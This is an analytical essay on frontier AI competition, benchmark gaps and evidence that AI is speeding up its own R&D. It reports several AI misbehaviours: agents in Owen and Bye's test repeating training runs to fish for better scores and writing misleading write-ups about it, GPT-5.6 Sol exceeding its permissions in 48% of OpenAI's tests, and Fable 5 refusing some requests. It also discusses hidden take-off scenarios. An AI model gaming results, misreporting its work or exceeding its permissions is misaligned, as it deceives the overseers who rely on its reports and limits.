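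Nearly three-quarters of the mistakes were errors in visual perception. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, so the method that produced the successes in mathematics does not automatically fix this weakness. Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for things that models get wrong, so a user asking ordinary questions would see far fewer errors.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on the definition of AGI. Legg and his colleagues required reliability, and a model that gets one in seven easy questions wrong when they are rephrased does not meet that standard. OpenAI's economic test is less strict, since a company might avoid many of the errors by running the model twice or having someone else read gauges.

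## What it means that the leading models were close together

Sacks's argument depended more on how close the leading models were to each other than on how good they were. His claim that they were close is about scores, and published scores are detailed enough to check it.

### The gaps in August 2025

When Sacks wrote, the best models of four American companies and a Chinese model that anyone could download were within about five points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and converts each gap into time at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year.

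| Model | Company | Score | Points behind GPT-5 | Months behind GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 146.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | Alibaba, China | 145.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 144.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The uncertainty in the scores is larger than these gaps. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 runs from about 146 to 158, so the order of the models below it is very uncertain. The scores also change as more test results come in. In the version Epoch AI published in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 140.5. Anyone who checked Sacks's claim against that version would have found Anthropic about eight months behind OpenAI.

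Sacks counted five American companies at the frontier. If he meant to include Meta, four is a safer count, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5 in the October version, more than a year behind GPT-5.

The Arena leaderboard instead measures which answers people prefer. Users vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) calculated that the ratings of the top two models differed by 4.9% in 2023 and by 0.7% in 2024. The difference between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 11.9% to 5.4% by early 2025.

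A percentage of a rating is hard to interpret, but chess players have a formula for turning ratings into chances. A model rated *d* points above another should win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026, Anthropic had a rating of 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters should prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. Anthropic led DeepSeek, the second-highest-rated Chinese company, by 79 points, which means voters should prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

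Arena ratings probably make strong models look more alike than they are. A request for a birthday poem gives two excellent models little opportunity to differ, and someone who asks for a proof may not be able to tell which answer is right. Stanford HAI also warned that a high ranking may partly reflect how well a company has adapted its model to the Arena. But Epoch AI's index, which relies on graded tests and has neither weakness, also shows the leading models close together, so Sacks was right that they were close.

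### Open-weight models at a discount

His figures for open-source models are harder to defend. He claimed that they offer 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost, but a percentage of capability has no clear meaning because none of these scales has a natural zero. Qwen3's score is 97% of GPT-5's. The original GPT-4's score is 84% of GPT-5's, but few people who went back to GPT-4 in 2025 would have said that it could do 84% of what GPT-5 could.

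Comparing models by percentage makes more sense on a single test, but the result depends on which test is used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, the best score seven months earlier was about 44%, so an open-weight model would have scored little more than half as high as the leader. On an easy test that every good model passes, it would have scored nearly as high as the leader.

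Epoch AI prefers to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The 2026 figure rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with.

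The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones has varied a great deal. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stanford HAI's figures show a similar pattern, with the best closed model only 0.5% ahead on the Arena in August 2024 and 3.3% ahead in March 2026. By October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Open-weight models therefore seem to have fallen slightly further behind since Sacks praised them, though a buyer who can wait half a year still gets roughly the capabilities that the leading models had.

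Epoch AI's table includes the computing power used for training, but not prices. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 7% as much computing power for Qwen3 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Alibaba paid for that training, but a customer's bill also depends on factors such as how many words the model generates before it answers.

Sacks's commercial point does not depend on the percentages. He expected many customers to accept a weaker model if it was cheap and they could adapt it, and people who test the strongest models agree that most work doesn't require them. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, for most purposes, Anthropic's newest flagship would not be appreciably better than its Claude Opus 5.5.

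### How specialised the models are

Sacks also wrote that the models were developing different strengths, and they do have them. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, September 2026) divided the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is similarly uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

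These are differences of degree. Astra's scores in its two subjects are six points apart, which equals about five months of progress at the usual pace, and the lower one is still 14 points above GPT-5's overall score. Stanford HAI found that as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Unlike a surgeon and an anaesthetist, the models can largely do each other's work. A programmer who had to use Astra instead of Fable 5.1 would have a model that scored only a few points lower.

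The differences are large enough to change which model comes first. Lee put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which combines a different set of tests, put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1. Neither model can be far ahead if two careful organisations disagree about which is better.

### What a close race can show

People have drawn three conclusions from how close the leading models were: that no company dominates AI, that runaway progress has not begun, and that AGI is far off. Sacks's post does not distinguish between these conclusions, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

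The closeness of the leading models is good evidence against dominance, and so are their prices. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens that a customer sent to GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million it produced, two and a half times the price of its previous flagship. Two months later, Anthropic undercut OpenAI by 20% with Fable 5.2 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). A company with no serious rival has little reason to do that. But scores and prices don't measure every source of power. A company with an ordinary model could still dominate because it owned most of the chips or already had most of the customers, which is how Sacks feared the market might end up.

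The evidence against a runaway is weaker. If one model had been improving itself much faster than the others in August 2025, and its owner had released it, the scores should have shown a large and growing gap. The scores showed no such gap, but they can't rule out a runaway that hasn't begun yet, or one happening inside a company with a model that outsiders can't test.

The closeness of the leading models is almost no evidence of how far away AGI is, because companies can be level with each other at any distance from it. It would mean more if they were close because they had all run into the same obstacle, which was roughly Gary Marcus's explanation, but then the scores should have stayed near 150. Instead, the best score rose by 24 points in fifteen months, and the leading companies were about as close at the end as at the beginning.

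Some people thought AGI was near even though the leading models were close together. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 a day or so before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested Astra might mark the start of an "AGI era". In November, Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Brockman was selling a product and Mollick was giving an impression, so neither remark settles whether AGI was near. But someone can consistently believe that AGI is close and that several companies will reach it at about the same time.

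### An illustration with two companies

An example with invented numbers shows why closeness between the leading models gives so little warning of faster progress. Company A's best model gains one point a month for two years. Then its models become good enough to speed up its research, and the monthly gain doubles every three months, to 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 points. Company B follows the same path three months later.

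| Month | Company A | Company B | Gap in points | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 3 months |
| 12 | 112 | 109 | 3 | 3 months |
| 24 | 124 | 121 | 3 | 3 months |
| 27 | 130 | 124 | 6 | 3 months |
| 30 | 142 | 130 | 12 | 3 months |
| 33 | 166 | 142 | 24 | 3 months |
| 36 | 214 | 166 | 48 | 3 months |

For two years, the gap is three points, smaller than the real gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Twelve months later it is 48 points, twice what the whole industry gained between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. Someone looking at the scores in month 24 could not tell whether the curve would steepen the next month, in ten years or never.

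B's lag never grows, even though A's models are helping to improve themselves, because B's research also speeds up once its own models reach the level that sped up A's. So the leader in a take-off can pull far ahead in capability while its rival stays the same number of months behind. As Bostrom argued, whether a three-month lead matters depends on how long the period of rapid improvement lasts.

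The gap between real companies can change. A's lead would grow if B's customers switched to A and A spent the added revenue on chips. It would shrink if B hired A's researchers or worked out A's methods. The model also assumes that the curve will steepen, so it can't be evidence for that. It shows only that, if the curve does steepen, the race should look close beforehand.

### Fifteen months of changing leaders

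The leading company keeps changing, which is a better reply for Sacks than the similarity of the scores. If being ahead helped a company get further ahead, the same company should have stayed in front. The next table lists the leader after each change since GPT-5. The scores up to March 2026 come from Epoch AI's May table, those for June from ProPakistani, those for September from Lee, and those for early November from Epoch AI's newsletter.

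| When | Leader | Score | Best from another company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 |
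| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 160 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 |
| Early November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 174 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 169 |

The lead changed hands seven times on these figures. Four of those times the margin was about a point, much less than the uncertainty, so it is safer to say that three companies have taken turns at or near the top. Astra's score also rose from 166 to 169 between September and November, which is another reason not to take small differences seriously.

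Fable 5.2's lead of five points was the largest in the table. It was equal to about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or about three months at the faster pace since GPT-5. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. Hong wrote that day that the two models jointly led the index.

OpenAI had been preparing GPT-6.2 Astra all along, but the public scores left it out until it was ready, so OpenAI appeared to do four months' work in eight days. The same problem affects any count of changes of leader, because companies release models in turn. Suppose that Company A in the illustration releases its best model every six months, including one in month 12 that scores 112. If B releases its best model in month 17, it will score 114 and take the lead. A will retake the lead a month later. B appears to have overtaken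 A, though it has been three months behind throughout.

Leapfrogging can also happen in the middle of a take-off. In month 35, B could release a model that scores 158 and pass the one A released in month 30, which scored 142. A's unreleased model would score 198 by then. Leapfrogging can continue as long as the rival's lag is shorter than the time between the leader's releases, although Sacks wrote that it shouldn't be possible in a rapid take-off.

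A weaker version of his reply is sound. If one company's AI had given it an advantage others could not match, its lead in months would have grown until its rivals' new models no longer beat its old ones. By November 2026 this had not happened to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Companies that fell behind could also catch up. Meta was more than a year behind in August 2025, but its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, less than three points below the best model then on sale. That September, Artificial Analysis rated a later version level with GPT-6 Astra in its index of coding agents.

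Whatever help AI was giving to research, it had not yet given any company a compounding lead that was visible to the public. This is stronger evidence than Sacks had when he wrote, because it covers fifteen more months and much more capable models. But it is equally consistent with all the leading companies speeding up together and with none of them speeding up.

### Leads that public scores may miss

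All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI cautions that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and that open-weight models may therefore be further behind than its figures show. The same reasoning applies to the gaps between closed companies.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected Anthropic's releases in 2026. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. They could test Fable 5, but it refused certain requests or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Some testers counted refusals as failures and others accepted the older model's answers, so Fable 5's published scores depend partly on that choice.

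A company in a real take-off would have strong reasons to hide it. It could use its best model to improve the next one, release something only slightly better than its rivals' products and still make plenty of money. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its model to itself for similar reasons. The public scores would look much as they have since August 2025.

The scores don't show that a hidden take-off is likely, since many other explanations fit them. A company that wanted to earn money from a lead also couldn't easily hide it forever. Fable 5.2 was only five points ahead when it appeared, which doesn't rule out an enormous lead among Anthropic's unreleased models but isn't evidence of one either. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as measurements of how much faster their researchers are working.

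### Whether rivalry makes AI safer

In the post that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Sacks wrote that competition "brings out the best in everyone". His argument is persuasive on concentrated power, his main worry, because a customer whom one company turns away can try another.

Critics fear different things, mainly that a company will lose control of its own system or will sell one that helps somebody do great harm. Close competition may make these more likely because it leaves companies less time for testing. A company four months ahead can test a model for up to four extra months and still release it before anyone else has an equal, but a company level with its rival would give up first place by waiting even a week. In November 2026, Anthropic was alone in first place for at most eight days.

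Outside testers have little time as well. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 2 September 2026 and replaced it 68 days later. A researcher who spent three months studying the model's behavior would have published her findings after most customers had moved on.

The number of companies matters too. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of a disastrous mistake in any year, and that one company's mistakes have no effect on another's. With five companies, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. These figures are made up, and Sacks could object to both assumptions. A monopoly without competitors to be compared with might be five times as careless, and so about as dangerous as the five companies together. If Srinivasan is right about a balance of power, the other four companies' AI might also limit the damage. How much would depend on whether the harm was slow enough to notice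 and possible to reverse.

Some evidence suggests that companies compete on safety as well as speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the most "aligned" in the world, meaning the best at doing what people intend. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it evidently thought that customers would care about the result. Anthropic made Fable 5 refuse some requests, although the model could have scored higher by answering them.

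Customers are most likely to reward safety that protects them. A business will pay for an agent that stays within its instructions, because one that exceeds them might delete the business's files. The business has less reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Competition therefore works better for making products reliable than for protecting other people. Censorship was the only danger to other people that Sacks's post discussed.

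The same problem is more serious for the open-source models he supports. He expected them to appeal to customers who want control over the models they use, but anyone else who downloads one gets the same control. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can monitor who uses Astra and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one with similar abilities will appear in about March or April 2027, and nobody will be able to withdraw it once it has been released.

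## Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development

In November 2025 Sacks said that AI was not yet on a track of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could do little to check this because AI companies held the evidence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about their own research, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and two groups of outside researchers gave AI agents entire research projects to carry out.

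### How AI helps to build better AI

Epoch AI divides frontier model development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing an idea, building the code and data, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to classify what the company's agents do.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it were trained on the easy problems first. She writes a program to sort the problems, trains one small model on the sorted set and another on the unsorted set, and compares them. If sorting helps, she tries it on a larger model, and eventually the company uses it in its next flagship model. An AI agent might write the program in ten minutes instead of a day, then monitor the training overnight and restart it after a crash. She could test several ideas in the time one used to take,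 so the flagship would be better or ready sooner. A better flagship could then do more of the work on its successor.

Bostrom pointed out that whether this loop speeds up also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose a company has just spent six months on a generation of models, and each generation takes 1.3 times as much work as the last.

| Effect of each new model on research speed | Next generation | The one after | The one after that |
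|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 months | 10.1 months | 13.2 months |
| 1.2 times faster | 6.5 months | 7.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.3 times faster | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 times faster | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 months |

AI's help makes progress accelerate only in the last row. In the second row, the company would need 7.8 months for its next generation without AI, but progress still slows down even with it. In the third row, the company releases a new generation every six months, so an outsider who knew only the release dates would see no sign that AI was contributing.

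### The steps that set the pace

No particular step has to be automated before AI can speed up research, but the steps that people still do limit how far the speed-up can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. The other 20 days, when people choose the question and judge the results, do not change. The 80 days shrink to 8, the project takes 28 days, and the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, then

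speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can be only partly divided among several processors.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI already speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, making that work another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Extending the original tenfold speedup to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9 times. For research to keep accelerating, each new model has to take over some of the work people were still doing. Otherwise the speedup approaches its ceiling, and the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows progress down again. Writing code and running experiments would be enough to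 start the loop, but it could not continue for long unless AI could also choose the experiments and judge the results.

The formula assumes that the company does the same work as before, only faster. But a researcher whose experiments take almost no time might run twenty of them instead of thinking about which two to run, replacing some judgement with trial and error. AI can also create work. If she has to spend ten extra days checking what the agents did, the project takes 38 days and the gain falls to 2.6.

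Some steps in AI development depend on computing power rather than on people. A training run that occupies all of a company's chips for two months will take just as long whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and a million virtual researchers would have to share the same chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits ease.

AI may be able to loosen that limit by making programs more efficient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which each new Claude model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic declined to release to the public, made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The same speedup in a flagship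 model's training run would let Anthropic do 52 times as much training on the same chips, but its engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from that code.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman set two targets that would test Sacks's doubts about automated researchers. He thought OpenAI could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

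On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had used its own metrics. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is useful, but it is also close to what Sacks had expected, a tool used by human researchers.

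OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. For each day of human work, the research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents. OpenAI counts eight hours as a day, so one agent running around the clock contributes three days, and the figure is equivalent to roughly one such agent per researcher. It measures how long the agents worked, including any work that produced nothing useful.

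OpenAI's success figures are more informative. Agents were succeeding more often at tasks of every length, but over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had many more chips than a year earlier, so agents don't explain the whole increase. Perhaps the most telling detail is that so few researchers were asking for technical help that one team stopped holding office hours.

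In July, OpenAI had given an example of an agent doing a larger part of the job. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself after a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) noted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page technical document for the new models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), did not mention it. According to the system card, none of the models reached the "High" level of self-improvement in the company's safety rules. A model can evidently do weeks of development work without reaching the level its maker considers a serious step towards self-improvement.

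OpenAI has kept its March 2028 date for the full researcher, 15 months from now. Others in the industry expect something similar. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about four times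 as much, and Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

In one experiment that went beyond coding, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

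Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model of November 2025 above the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong. The improvement over five months is more interesting, although it too depends on one Claude model's ratings of another.

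Sceptics noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few days earlier, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement, as Scientific American reported. A company about to go public has a reason to describe its product as powerful, so measurements by outsiders deserve more weight than its own.

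### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied the AI they used for the work.

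METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

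When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic adapts its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has also risen about 1.4 times as fast since GPT-5 as before. The two calculations use similar data, so they are not independent.

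Anthropic's pace could have increased for reasons other than AI, such as buying more chips. But METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives about the same speedup if AI makes half of the work ten times faster and doesn't change the rest.

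It is also much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, with a weaker model. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them. But even if each researcher produces four times as much, the company's models could improve only twice as fast, because everyone waits for the same chips or for the same few people to make decisions.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's main indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated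 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks of the kind a benchmark can grade, so it does not show that Anthropic's models are gaining judgement twice as fast. Despite these limits, it is good evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development by the autumn of 2026, at least at one company. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the following year.

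### Two answers from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and a larger organisational effort.

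On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to contradict this. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He was using the term in its milder sense, to mean AI that helps to build its successors.

The October report deserves more weight, because it contains measurements and because a company has little to gain by playing down its own technology. But Kavukcuoglu could still be partly right. The 88% counts how often people take part, regardless of how long they spend, so it includes a programmer who takes ten minutes to correct a change that would once have taken her all day. The company in the earlier example would also see steady progress if AI's help exactly offset the growing difficulty of the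 work. Google's figures rule out a large acceleration, but AI may have kept progress from slowing.

There may also be a real difference between Anthropic and Google. They organise their research differently and use different models, and Google might get the same benefit a few months later.

### Giving AI a whole research project

Inside a company, people and AI work together, so it is hard to tell how much the AI could do alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for Epoch AI. They chose a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and two models that had never seen the paper describing it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access, to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

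On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for this and excluded gains from outside the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups were misleading about this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such a system would need people to check every result, which would add to the work that AI does not speed up.

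The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra based its method on the paper and got the highest score, but neither model fully solved the task. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the human method and abandoned it after several bad results. The models therefore had trouble making a good idea work, as well as coming up with one.

Kirgis and colleagues used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would conference submissions. One question was how to control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days,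 $3,000 to spend on AI and a separate allowance for chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the people Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. Their first ideas were also similar to the human authors' ideas. But the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

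The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early and stayed with bad ones too long. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and wrote about the least interesting ones. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

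Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and might have preferred their own approach. All of these models are also now at least a generation old. Owen and Bye wrote that recent models did far better at such work than models from a year earlier would have. But Hong found in November that the newest models still tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

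AI does much better when the goal is a single number. In August, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, set agents to work on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method. The winning entries combined techniques similar to ones people had already published.

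How much this matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that truly new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can only improve a score may already be able to do most of the work that advances AI. If progress depends more on choosing the right question, they still cannot do the most valuable part. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research.

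### The automated researcher a year later

This evidence makes it possible to test Sacks's argument in the Andreessen Horowitz interview that companies cannot use automated researchers to reach AGI because building those researchers would require AGI.

Sacks was right that a complete researcher is much harder to build than the phrase suggests. He said a researcher must set objectives and change direction when something fails, and these were among the things the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst. They were capable of the engineering long before they could do a researcher's whole job. OpenAI's intern also works on well-defined tasks under human direction.

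But Sacks's conclusion does not follow, because AI can start to speed up its own development before it can do all of a researcher's work. At Anthropic, models that could not have written an acceptable research paper alone probably nearly doubled the pace of progress. Each model can help build a slightly better one, which can then do slightly more of the work. The final system may well deserve the name AGI, but the earlier systems that helped build it would not have needed to. Engineers made the first precise machine tools in much the same way, using cruder tools to make better ones.

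Sacks could reply that this may take a very long time. If people's judgement makes up a fifth of the work and AI never learns to supply it, research can never become more than five times faster. Anthropic is more optimistic and imagines people doing only the single-digit percentage of the work that consists of setting directions. If that share were 5%, research could become up to twenty times faster. Even a fivefold speedup would fit a decade of progress into two years. Karpathy's estimate that AGI was ten years away, which Sacks cited with approval, would shrink accordingly if the computing power were available.

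The dispute is therefore about whether AI is acquiring the judgement that research needs, and how fast. Anthropic's 129 moments suggest, by an imperfect measure, that it is doing so on a small scale, but the failed papers suggest that it still lacked much of that judgement in the summer of 2026.

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei treated self-improvement as close enough to justify slowing AI development. He proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", but still rejected a halt to development.

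Amodei described self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from things AI companies have done for years, such as using a model to write code that filters data, to a model building its successor, which builds the next one, without people taking part or understanding what is happening. He wrote that AI could not yet do the latter but might be able to in the near future. To keep companies away from that extreme, he suggested requiring them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

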